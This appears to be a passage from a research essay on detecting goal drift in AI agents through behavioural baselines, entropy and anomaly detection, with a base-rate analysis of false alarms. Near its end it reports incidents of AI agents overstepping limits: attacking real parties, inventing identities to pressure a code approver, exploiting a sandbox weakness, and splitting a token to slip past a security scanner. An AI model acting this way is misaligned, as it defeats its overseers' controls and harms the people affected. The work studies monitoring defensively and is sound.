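One remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each type of task, so that retail runs are compared with other retail runs. Each phase of a run can also have its own baseline. Aegis compared a run's last four calls with its first four. A monitor could instead compare them with the last four calls of earlier retail runs, and the run that ended with an exchange would then probably look normal. But a person or program has to identify the task and phase, and any mistake means comparing the run with the wrong baseline.

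Another option is to compare an agent with other copies that do the same work at the same time. If all the copies receive a new tool or a seasonal rush of refund requests, their logs change together and none stands out. The drawback is that the comparison also hides a shared fault, such as one that may arise when every copy reads the same poisoned document.

The peers also need to run the same model. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that had the same scaffolding and almost equal success rates but different models. They used six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent on exploration and the number of tests run. All 60 pairs differed significantly on at least two measures.

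To find out how much of this could be noise, they split each agent's repeated runs of every task into two halves and compared the halves using the same tests.

| Measures that differed | Agent compared with itself | Agents with different models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of six | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

The first figure is close to the 26% chance of at least one false alarm from six independent tests at the 5% level. Requiring three measures to change removes nearly all of these false alarms. An operator could run the same check before trusting any alarm. However, each comparison used at least 50 tasks, with two runs of each task in each half, which is much more data than a monitor has when it must judge a single run.

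Finer baselines make this shortage worse. Suppose an operator has 4,000 logged calls from an agent with six tools and sorts them by five task types, two phases and eight users. Each of the 80 groups then has 50 calls on average. The divergence between two samples of 50 calls has to exceed 0.08 bits to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.001 bits for two samples of 4,000. Testing all 80 groups at that level would also produce about four false alarms per round if nothing had changed.

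Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent software and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. A typical pairing's scores varied more between identical runs than the average scores differed between pairings. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. They scored the finished programs rather than the agents' actions, so an operator who compares tool use might need more or fewer runs.

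The number of runs needed also depends on the model. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a set of web-development tasks three times with several recent models. The standard deviation of the score was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The number of runs needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so by these figures Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 would need about 39 times as many runs as Fable 5. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only three runs per model, and it again concerns scores rather than actions.

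### Updating the baseline

After a model update, the operator can discard the old baseline and learn a new one. The alarm has no reliable basis for comparison until enough runs have accumulated. Any wrong goal in the new version would also count as normal under the new baseline. Running the old and new versions side by side on a fixed set of tasks before the switch would show what changed, but it requires extra runs, and a person has to judge whether the differences are acceptable.

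A baseline that updates continuously avoids these restarts, but it can absorb slow drift. Suppose an agent makes 200 calls a week, and the share of calls that send something rises by one percentage point each week, from 10% to 50% over 40 weeks. In week 21, the share is 30%, and the average over the previous four weeks is 27.5%. The difference of 2.5 points is smaller than its standard error of about 3.6 points, which is too small to justify an alarm that week, and the same is true in every other week. Against a baseline frozen after the first four weeks, the difference in week 21 would be 18.5 points, or more than five standard errors.

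Detection can be slow even with a frozen baseline. For the simulated agent that moved to riskier tools, Fernandez combined divergence from a frozen baseline with ratings of the tools' risk and a measure of delegation. The combined score crossed its alarm level at step 256 of 300, and at step 794 when Fernandez lengthened the simulation to 1,000 steps.

Ordinary variation can also hide slow drift from alarms that use a fixed baseline. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested such alarms on simulated robots while gradually corrupting their sensor readings. The alarms compared a model's prediction errors with its errors during 300 normal steps. Below a certain rate of corruption, they almost never detected it within the run, and slightly above that rate they almost always did. For one type of robot, changing the alarm's settings changed this threshold roughly tenfold.

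Hong could predict the threshold well from the alarm's settings for three of the four robots, but one formula for all four fitted poorly. With the noisiest robot, alarms went off in 12% to 44% of runs that had almost no corruption. These robots were not language models, and their sensors failed while their goals stayed fixed. But the same problem is likely if an operator sets an alarm on one type of task and uses it on another.

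An operator could keep both a moving baseline to detect sudden changes and a frozen one to detect slow changes. But the frozen baseline would raise the same alarm in week 21 if the agent's users had just started asking for more emails.

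## What behaviour analytics learned from human users, and its extension to AI agents

Security teams had to tell harmless changes in behaviour from dangerous ones long before AI agents existed. If an employee starts sending twice as many emails, they may have a new customer, or an intruder may be using their password. Decades of work on this problem led to user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that learns each user's or machine's normal activity and flags departures from it. Much of the early research used logs of the commands people typed, which are much like logs of an agent's tool calls.

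### How the software scores a user

Dorothy Denning proposed the basic idea of behaviour analytics in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which is that software can detect abuse of a computer system by comparing each user's activity with a statistical profile of their past activity. She assumed that anyone who abuses a system will use it abnormally. For example, an intruder with a stolen password might log in at an unusual hour or from an unusual place.

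A modern UEBA product typically works in four steps.

1. It turns raw logs into features, such as the number of files a user downloads each day, the hours at which they log in and the systems they open.
2. It builds a baseline of these features for each user from past activity.
3. It compares the user with peers, such as colleagues in the same department.
4. It gives points for each departure from the baseline and adds them up to a risk score.

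Suppose an accountant usually downloads about 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. One day the accountant logs in at 3 a.m., downloads 60 files and opens the payroll database for the first time. The software might add 30 points for the downloads, 15 for the hour and 25 for the database, for a score of 70. If most of the accounts department also opened the payroll database that week because of an audit, the software might cut the 25 points to 5. The vendor or the operator chooses the points, so the score helps decide whom to look at first but isn't the probability that the accountant is stealing.

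### Impostors in 50 users' command logs

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested whether software could detect an impostor, or masquerader, from the commands typed in someone else's account. They recorded the first 15,000 commands of about 70 Unix users. For privacy reasons, they kept only the command names, not the arguments, so their data resemble an agent log that holds only tool names.

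They picked 50 users as targets and used the other 20 as impostors. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as the baseline. The researchers divided the rest into 100 blocks of 100 commands and inserted blocks from the impostors' logs. An impostor had a 1% chance of appearing at each block and, once there, an 80% chance of staying for the next, so the average stay was five blocks. This produced 40 intrusions, making up 4.7% of the data. The investigators did not know where the intrusions were when they ran their methods.

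| Method | What makes a block suspicious | Impostor blocks caught | Normal blocks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | commands new to this user, especially ones that few others use | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | unusual pairs of successive commands | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | another user's habits explain the block better | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | the block compresses poorly together with the user's history | 34.2% | 5.0% |
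| Sequence-match | few matches with the user's past ten-command sequences | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| IPAM | the next command is often not among the four most expected | 41.1% | 2.7% |

The first four methods were meant to have a false-positive rate of 1%, but all four exceeded it. When Schonlau and colleagues varied the thresholds to compare methods fairly, the best ones missed about 70% of impostor blocks at a false-positive rate of 1% and about 30% at 5%. Detection was also slow. With false positives held at 1%, most methods caught 15% to 30% of intrusions after the first block and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks, or 1,000 commands. An agent that makes eight calls to arrange a meeting would finish long before that.

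Even a false-alarm rate of 1.4% produces about two false alarms for a user who types 15,000 commands, or 150 blocks. The busiest users in the study typed that many commands in a few days. False alarms also tended to come in long series, perhaps because the user had started a different kind of work.

The uniqueness method did best at false-positive rates between 1% and 5%, although it was the easiest to compute. Each time a user types a command that is missing from their own baseline, the method adds

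1 − (number of users who have used the command) / (number of all users)

to the score. A command that 10 of the 50 users have used adds 0.8, and one that nobody has used adds 1. Familiar commands subtract from the score, and the method divides the total by the number of commands in the block. The order of the commands makes no difference, but their names and the habits of other users do. Tool entropy leaves out both.

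Compression, the closest of the six methods to a measure of entropy, did worst. Shannon showed that a source's entropy limits how far its output can be compressed, so the extra space a new block needs roughly measures how unpredictable the block is, given the user's history. The parallel to action entropy is loose, since the method measures how well the block fits the past, not how diverse it is. But like a high-entropy alarm, it could miss a repetitive impostor, whose commands would take little extra space.

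One impostor of this kind in the data repeated the sequence "sed", "ln", "sh" for several hundred commands in user 9's log. The real user 9 had typed all three commands before, so the uniqueness score fell, and the repetition lowered the compression score too. The methods that examine transitions raised an alarm because user 9 had never typed "ln" straight after "sed" or "sh" straight after "ln".

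Schonlau and colleagues also found a problem with baselines that update themselves. To keep impostors' commands out of the baseline, the compression method replaced old data only after a stretch without alarms. That made the stored behaviour increasingly uniform, so the threshold fell until normal variation looked like an attack. The previous section described the opposite fault, in which a moving baseline absorbs slow drift. An operator who excludes suspicious data to prevent that may make the baseline too uniform.

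### What better methods could not fix

Other researchers adopted the same data as a standard benchmark and improved on the results. Maxion and Townsend (2004), in *Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis*, used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that was already common for sorting texts. It asks whether a block looks more like the user's work or like everyone else's:

score = Σ nₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

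Here nₖ is the number of times command k occurs in the block, pₖ is its share of the user's baseline commands, and qₖ is its share of other users' commands. If "mail" makes up 10% of the user's commands and 1% of other people's, each "mail" in the block multiplies the odds that the user typed it by ten.

*A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, by Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo, reports that the classifier caught 61.5% of impostor blocks at a false-positive rate of 1.3%. The uniqueness method caught 39.4% at 1.4%, so the classifier's detection rate was 56% higher, which is the improvement Maxion and Townsend report. The survey also lists a later variant of the classifier that caught 75% at 1.3%. The classifier and this variant both rely mainly on how often each command occurs, so command names can carry a good deal of information if the analyst keeps track of which command is which.

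It is less clear what these figures measure. The "impostors" were colleagues doing ordinary work, and none was trying to steal anything. Schonlau and colleagues chose them as a worst case because a real intruder would probably behave more strangely. But Ben Salem and colleagues object that the classifiers essentially pick out one known user from a set of known users. Maxion and Townsend also concluded from their error analysis that this type of data has a serious flaw that hinders detection.

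This objection matters a great deal for agents. A masquerade detector is built to detect a different person's habits, and Schonlau's experiment tested this by changing the user. An agent that drifts from its goal, or obeys an attacker's email, is still the same model with the same habits. The habits do change when the operator switches to a new model, even though that model may have exactly the right goal. Badertdinov and Golubev could usually recognise a combination of model, scaffolding and settings from a few habits, which suggests that masquerade methods would be good at detecting model updates.

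In their survey, Ben Salem and colleagues distinguish masqueraders from traitors. A traitor uses their own account, knows the systems and may behave normally while doing harm. They consider profiling less suitable for finding traitors, except where it picks up subtle changes in behaviour, and suggest decoys, such as planted files or records that no legitimate task requires. A misaligned agent resembles a traitor because it has always worked under its own account and its past behaviour is its baseline. An operator could give the agent access to a fake payroll file as a decoy. Opening the file would be suspicious even without a baseline to compare it with, although a curious or careless agent might open it too.

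Some researchers got better results by choosing behaviour more closely tied to what an impostor wants. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* starts from the idea that people know where their own files are, while an intruder has to look around. The researchers sorted commands and Windows applications into broader types of action and collected their own normal and masquerade data. Their model of search behaviour caught all the masqueraders with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. The data differ from Schonlau's, so one can't compare the two results directly, but the reasoning seems sound. The approach would help less with a hijacked agent whose planted instructions already specify which file to take.

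In one experiment described in the survey, a detector trained only on the user's own commands could do as well as one also trained on other users' commands, so an operator with a single agent is not necessarily at a disadvantage. In another, the best window size depended on the length of the shortest unfamiliar sequence in an attack. Nobody can know that length in advance, so it isn't obvious whether a monitor should look at an agent's last 5, 20 or 100 calls.

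Real records of insider attacks are scarce, because companies seldom publish them and some attacks go unnoticed. Many researchers therefore use simulated office logs from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. One widely used version has 1,000 simulated employees, 70 of them malicious, and a later version has 4,000, five of them malicious. The labels are reliable, but a program generated both the normal work and the attacks from a few scenarios. A detector may learn patterns specific to that program, as happened with Pinjari and Saint-Germain's synthetic runs. The designers also chose the share of malicious employees, so it cannot be used to estimate the share in a real company.

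### Where entropy worked

Researchers in intrusion detection have used entropy with some success, in two rather different ways.

In 2001, Lee and Xiang's *Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* proposed using entropy to help design anomaly detectors. The idea was to measure how regular a system's normal records are before building a detector. If a user's log contains only the command "mail", its entropy is zero, and one simple rule will catch anything else, such as a file transfer. If the log contains many types of event in unpredictable order, a detector has to be more complex and will probably do worse.

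Lee and Xiang applied this to records of sendmail, a program that delivers email. Earlier researchers had found that sendmail makes its requests to the operating system in short, consistent sequences, but they had chosen the sequence length by trial and error. Lee and Xiang calculated the conditional entropy of the next request given the previous ones, for sequences of 3 to 19 requests, and used it to decide how much history a detector should use. They also used relative entropy (KL divergence) to check whether a detector built on one set of records would suit another.

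An operator of AI agents could do the same by calculating the conditional entropy of each agent's normal tool calls before buying or building an alarm. An agent that takes the same steps in the same order for every purchase request would have low entropy, so a baseline would be useful for it. A general assistant would have high entropy, so a sequence alarm would probably raise many false alarms. Used this way, entropy describes the agent's job, and the operator doesn't have to interpret a rise or fall as a change of goal.

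Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, used entropy itself to detect anomalies. They studied traffic on Abilene and Géant, two large networks that connected research institutions in the United States and Europe. Each packet carries a source address, a destination address, a source port and a destination port, and the port numbers indicate the service involved. They calculated the entropy of each of these four fields for each five-minute period.

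Their main example is a port scan, in which an attacker tries many ports on a few machines to find a weakness. This spreads traffic across ports but concentrates it on a few addresses, so the entropy of destination ports rises while that of destination addresses falls. In the real scan they show, the number of packets sent to the most common destination address rose from about 30 to over 500 in one period.

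To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose 960 packets are normally spread evenly over 32 ports and 32 addresses, so that each port and each address gets 30. Each field has an entropy of 5 bits. A scan then adds 480 packets, all to one of those addresses and each to a different new port.

| Field | Entropy before | Entropy during the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Destination port | 5.00 bits | 7.22 bits |
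| Destination address | 5.00 bits | 4.14 bits |

Lakhina and colleagues report that their method could detect anomalies that made up about 1% of an average flow of traffic, and that almost all its detections mattered to network operators. In the real example, the port scan was hard to see in packet or byte counts but stood out clearly in the entropies.

Three conditions helped. Samples were large, since even the single flow in their example carried roughly 500 to 2,500 recorded packets every five minutes. The four fields together gave a pattern that fitted a particular kind of attack. The attacks also had to change the spread of traffic to work, because scanning a thousand ports means sending packets to a thousand ports. A trading agent, by contrast, can drift without using more or fewer tools.

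The study's criterion for success was looser too. Its anomalies included equipment failures and sudden crowds of legitimate visitors, which a network operator also wants to know about. Someone looking for goal drift would count most such alarms as false. Lakhina and colleagues also noticed that entropy tended to rise with the amount of traffic, the same effect that makes an agent's long runs look more diverse than its short ones.

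Addresses and ports correspond more to a tool call's arguments than to its name, so some hijacks would show up in entropy if the operator logged the right argument. Suppose the email assistant arranges ten meetings like the budget meeting, making 80 calls in total, 20 of which send confirmations, two to each of ten colleagues. Its tool entropy is 1.75 bits and its recipient entropy is 3.32 bits. If an attacker then makes it send a fraudulent message to 200 other contacts, tool entropy falls to 1.02 bits and recipient entropy rises to 7.69 bits. Few operators would need entropy to notice this, since the assistant has sent 220 emails instead of 20. The single email with the draft budget does not resemble a port scan, because it does not spread across many recipients.

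### Why anomaly detection seldom left the laboratory

Security teams made little use of machine learning to find unknown attacks, despite many good results in research. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which concerns network traffic. They argue that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding new ones, and that errors do more harm in security than in, say, product recommendations. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can do serious damage.

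The point most relevant to agents is what Sommer and Paxson call the semantic gap. An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. They also stress that normal traffic varies far more than people expect, and that researchers lack realistic data to test on. They advise aiming anomaly detection at a narrow, well-understood threat and finding out why the detector gives the results it does. Lakhina's port scans fit this advice fairly well, but a change in an agent's goal fits it badly.

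Analysts' accounts suggest that the gap persists. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022). Participants described high rates of false alarms that they had to check by hand. In many of these cases, the event that the tool was meant to detect had happened, but for a legitimate reason that the tool did not take into account. The researchers call these cases benign triggers.

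A drift alarm would constantly be triggered by benign changes, for example when the email assistant gets its scheduling tool and stops reading messages. Better statistics would not remove that alarm, because the mix of tools really has changed. To dismiss it, the analyst needs to know that someone installed a new tool.

Too many alarms can make a system useless even if some are correct. Schonlau and colleagues wrote in 2001 that staff often received so many alarms that they partly or completely ignored them.

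Defenders of UEBA can reply that this criticism applies to a use that is now uncommon. The software mostly ranks cases for people to review and seldom locks an account because of one anomaly, so even a weak signal can help if it moves the right case up the list. Schonlau and colleagues had similarly advised against using any of their methods as the only means of detection, and said that combining them with other evidence could reduce false alarms.

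Ranking does limit the analysts' workload, however bad the software is, but it can still leave a thief's account unreviewed. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 accounts and its analysts can review 20 a day. If just 0.5% of the harmless accounts score higher than the thief's, about 50 accounts come before it in the queue and nobody reviews it that day. Stefan Axelsson's base-rate argument, that most alarms from even a good detector are false when attacks are rare, applies to a ranked list as well.

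Ben Salem and colleagues cite a study of insider attacks in banking and finance in which people outside the security team usually discovered the incidents, mostly through manual procedures. The study is old and covers one industry, but it suggests that a colleague who notices an odd payment may be better able to tell what it means than someone relying on a profile of the payer's habits.

### Agents are easier to profile than people, and harder

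Unusual behaviour should in some ways be easier to detect in agents than in people. Schonlau and colleagues note that it is easier to spot among similar users than among diverse ones, and almost half the commands in their baseline data occurred in only one user's log. An agent often has one job, and a company that runs 50 copies of the same customer-service agent has a much more uniform population. The company can also repeat one task many times to measure an agent's ordinary variation, which it can't do with employees.

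People's habits usually change gradually, but a model update can change all 50 copies overnight. The nearest human equivalent would be a company that replaces its whole staff at once and keeps the old user names.

Many features that work for people are also missing or less useful for agents. An agent may run at any hour from a data centre, so an odd login time or location means little. An attacker can manipulate an agent without logging in, by planting a sentence in an email that the agent reads, and this attack has no obvious counterpart to Denning's intruder at an unusual terminal.

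Shared accounts cause a more practical problem. Suppose ten agents use one account and each makes 100 calls a day, 5 of which send something outside the company. If one agent starts making 25 such calls, their share of its own calls rises from 5% to 25%, about nine standard errors above a long baseline. In the account's combined log, the share rises only from 5% to 7%, or about three standard errors. An agent that works through an employee's account can also distort the employee's profile. If the employee used to send 20 emails a day and the agent sends 200, either the operator gets an alarm every day or the detector learns a baseline that would let a thief send 200 emails unnoticed. Giving each agent its own identity would solve much of this problem, and it would help investigators even without an anomaly detector.

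An agent may make 100 calls in the time a person needs for a few, so data accumulate faster. But it may also finish a harmful task in its first minute, and an analyst may not review the case until an hour later. Human review therefore works less well for a fast agent than for a person who steals slowly, unless the operator also makes risky actions wait for approval.

### The first products for agents

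Security organisations have nevertheless started to recommend baselines for agents. In their OWASP list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues advise operators who worry about goal hijacking to monitor agents continuously and keep a baseline of normal behaviour that covers the agent's goal as well as its use of tools. They also recommend an alert when either changes unexpectedly. This involves much more than counting tool names, and the advice comes without tests of how well such alerts work.

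Google's Agent Anomaly Detection combines behavioural statistics with a language model. It was in private preview in September 2026, according to *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The system analyses agents' logs in layers, which Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes as follows.

1. Fast statistical and lightweight machine-learning models scan the logs for outliers, which reduces the amount of traffic that needs closer attention.
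2. A reasoning step examines the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains why in plain language. Pogorelec describes it as using a large language model.
3. A further analysis looks at individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

Pogorelec gives the example of an inventory agent with a tool called "list_inventory". A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly with different offsets until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Nothing fails and the agent breaks no explicit rule, but the pattern of use is unusual.

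For a catalogue of 5,000 items, this would take 50 calls. Their tool entropy is zero, as in a loop, but the offsets show that each call returns new items. No statistic of the calls can show whether the user is doing a stocktake or copying the catalogue for a competitor, because that depends on who the user is and what they are entitled to see. So it makes sense to use statistics only to select the session and leave interpretation to something that can read the request.

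This division of labour saves money because a language model does not have to read every session, but the system can only catch bad sessions that the first pass flags. If the first pass flagged 60% of bad sessions and the language model recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 54% overall, and a better language model could not raise that above 60%. The first pass might not flag an email assistant that sends one extra message. Google Cloud does not specify which statistics the first pass uses, so they may or may not include entropy, and they may cover arguments that would make the extra message stand out.

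The system also lacks two of the advantages of tool-name statistics. An operator has to record the contents of prompts and responses, which may be sensitive, and pay for a language model to read some of them. The analysis runs separately from the agent to avoid slowing it down. Google Cloud calls the analysis near real-time, but the agent may already have carried out an action by the time the system reports it.

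Google Cloud says the system covers four of OWASP's ten risks: tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, cascading failures and rogue agents. The system also covers excessive use of computing resources. Google Cloud does not list goal hijacking, which OWASP ranks first, under that name, but the description of tool misuse includes indirect prompt injection. The rogue agents category includes those that abandon their assigned role or depart from their instructions, which is close to goal drift. Detecting such a departure seems to require the reasoning step, because the system would have to read the instructions to recognise it.

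Exabeam extended its UEBA software to agents under the name Agent Behavior Analytics. In the post *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics*, Chelmo (2026), the company's director of product marketing, says that the product links related events into sessions and checks whether an agent or user has done something before. Chelmo describes agents as non-human insiders and argues that suspicious activity usually lies in the pattern of events rather than in a single event.

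The specific detections Chelmo lists are narrower than that. They cover violations of guardrails, the rules meant to keep an AI system from doing or saying certain things. One flags an abnormal number of violations, one flags any violation, and three flag a first violation, either for the user or for the user's department or organisation. A first violation is probably worth knowing about, but these alerts depend on another system having already recognised that a rule was broken. An agent that pursues the wrong goal through permitted actions would not trigger them.

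Neither Google Cloud's documentation nor Exabeam's post gives a false-positive rate, recall or any other error rate for agents. The practical way to find out is for a customer to run the product on its own past logs. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says the company is working on custom detectors that users will be able to check against past traffic. An operator could then count how many ordinary sessions a detector flags, but measuring how many bad sessions it misses would also require past sessions in which the agent is known to have gone wrong.

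## False alarms when drift is rare

Even if drifting agents left unusual logs, most alarms could still be false when drift is rare, and the fourth premise would then fail.

### Counting true and false alarms

Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a month, and 100 of these runs, or 1%, are bad. The company's detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
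|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The detector catches nine bad runs in ten, but only 90 of the 585 runs it flags are bad, a precision of 15%. On a test set in which half the runs were bad, its precision would be 95%.

If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r b / (r b + f (1 − b))

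This is Bayes' rule. The term r b is the share of all runs that are bad and flagged, and f (1 − b) is the share that are normal and flagged. An equivalent form uses odds:

odds that a flagged run is bad = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The ratio r/f is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely a bad run is to be flagged than a normal one. Here it is 18, so a flag raises the odds that a run is bad from 1:99 to 18:99, which is again a probability of 15%.

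### Why false positives set the limit

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to a small computer site with a couple of dozen users. He assumed the site has 1,000,000 log records and two intrusions each day, with each intrusion affecting ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
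|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Raising recall from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is right by only about 1.4. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its value multiplies those odds by ten, and the rate can in principle keep falling. Axelsson therefore concluded that the false-positive rate limits an intrusion detector far more than recall does. He put the acceptable rate at about 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had much higher rates, and he estimated that between one in ten and one in 1,000 alarms from such systems would be right.

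Axelsson thought that staff would lose faith in a detector if half its alarms were false. He based this on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, since nobody had done such experiments in computer security. He acknowledged that his other figures were also assumptions. For example, he assumed that an intrusion affects ten records, but an impostor who stays for days affects many more, which would make the requirement less strict.

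The base rate and the false-positive rate also have to refer to the same unit, such as calls or runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an agent's calls and its errors are independent, it will flag about 8% of normal runs of eight calls.

### A detector built for agents

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports error rates for a detector designed for agents. The detector looks for silent failures, in which an agent doesn't complete its task but reports no error and ends the conversation politely. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and customer-service tasks from tau-bench.

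The detector learns what is normal from successful runs alone, so it needs no examples of failure.

1. It records the model's internal activations just before each action and calculates the mean and standard deviation of each of the 4,096 numbers across the successful runs.
2. For each step of a new run, it measures how far the activations are from those means, in standard deviations. The run's score is that of its most unusual step.
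3. It also measures how much the run's text differs from the text of successful runs, and checks whether any tool returned an error.
4. It puts the three scores on a common scale, adds them up and flags the run if the total exceeds a threshold set on successful runs.

Naagarajan and Streif compared the activation score with simpler methods, some of which need only the log of tool calls. For one of these, they recorded which tools followed which in successful runs, then scored each new run by its share of transitions not in that record and by how often it called the same tool twice in a row. The results below come from 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded.

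| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verdict of another language model (Mistral 24B) | 0.43 |
| Difference from the text of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Repeated calls and repeated transitions | 0.57 |
| Unfamiliar transitions between tools | 0.62 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Internal activations | 0.79 |

The two methods closest to a diversity measure, those based on repetition and transitions, did worse than counting steps. Length was also an inconsistent signal, since failing runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks.

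The results are weak partly because most failures were omissions. In a check of 596 failed runs, only 11.1% contained a point after which the agent could no longer reach the goal. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human, which requires no repetition or unusual tool. The repetition method gave a score above zero to 27.2% of failing runs and 14.1% of successful ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If 1% of runs failed, about 2% of the runs flagged for any repetition would be failures.

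The combined detector did better, with a recall of 63.2% at a false-positive rate of 10% on a smaller set of 165 runs. Its precision was 98%, but only because 144 of those runs had failed. Naagarajan and Streif calculated what precision would be if failures were rarer, and the last row extends their calculation to one bad run in 10,000.

| Share of runs that fail | Precision at 5% false positives | Precision at 10% false positives |
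|---|---|---|
| 87% (the test set) | 99% | 98% |
| 5% | 38% | 25% |
| 1% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 0.06% |

In the bottom right-hand case, about one alarm in 1,600 is true. An operator with a million runs would get 63 true alarms and 99,990 false ones.

For half the alarms to be right, flagged bad runs and flagged normal runs must be equally common, so

f = r b / (1 − b) = 0.632 × 0.0001 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.006%

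That is about one false alarm in 16,000 normal runs. The calculation also assumes that recall would stay at 63.2%, which is optimistic, because even halving the false-positive rate lowered recall to 57.6%.

The test set is far too small to show whether any threshold could achieve this. Its 10% false-positive rate comes from two flagged runs out of 21 successful ones, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.006% would require roughly 47,000 normal runs without a false alarm.

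### How often agents really go wrong

Nobody has a good estimate of how often deployed agents drift from their goals. Two organisations have published counts of related behaviour, which differ greatly.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on how it monitors coding agents inside the company. Its monitor was a language model that read everything the agents saw and did, including their written reasoning. Over tens of millions of runs, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by deliberate tests. If there were 20 million runs, that is one alert per 20,000 runs.

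The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous capabilities, found a much higher rate in one security exercise. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8%). In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve it.

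The conditions in the AISI exercise made such behaviour much more likely. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were mostly doing ordinary programming work.

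The AISI runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 10 runs are therefore not independent, which makes the 8% less certain.

The two organisations counted different things as well. AISI reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert readers, and counted actions that it judged to be outside the scope of the test. OpenAI's figure is a count of alerts, which includes false alarms and leaves out anything the monitor missed. To estimate the number of true cases, one would need the monitor's precision and recall:

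true cases = alerts × precision / recall

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 alerts were genuine. There would then be about 330 bad runs in all if the monitor caught 90% of them, but 3,000 if it caught only 10%.

Even if all 1,000 alerts were false, the false-positive rate would be only 0.005% (1,000 in 20 million). So a monitor that reads content can apparently keep false alarms as rare as the earlier calculation requires, at least for alerts of this severity. But a monitor that never raised an alarm would have no false positives, so this figure is useful only alongside an estimate of recall.

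Neither count measures goal drift in the strict sense. AISI concluded that its agents acted as they did to complete their assigned task. OpenAI likewise described models that were too eager to work around restrictions to achieve a user's goal. These agents used unacceptable means but kept their original goal.

The base rate also depends on the model. In AISI's exercise, 9 of the 10 runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 43 attempts. The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 35 attempts, and the remaining five models had none. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that tamper with software other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Switching models may therefore change the precision of an alarm even if the detector stays the same.

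If Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector worked as well on unsanctioned actions as on silent failures, about one alarm in three would be correct at AISI's 8% rate of bad runs. Only about one alarm in 3,200 would be correct if one run in 20,000 were bad.

### Judging the whole run

Longer runs have a higher base rate, because the agent has more opportunities to do something wrong. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 per hour, a 100-hour run would have a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

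OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's trial of a model that could work for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, its user had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions called for submitting them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the enclosure meant to limit its access, and then submitted the results publicly.

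In another case, a security scanner detected an access token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole token. OpenAI notes that each step of such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, but says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned the system to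 interrupt less.

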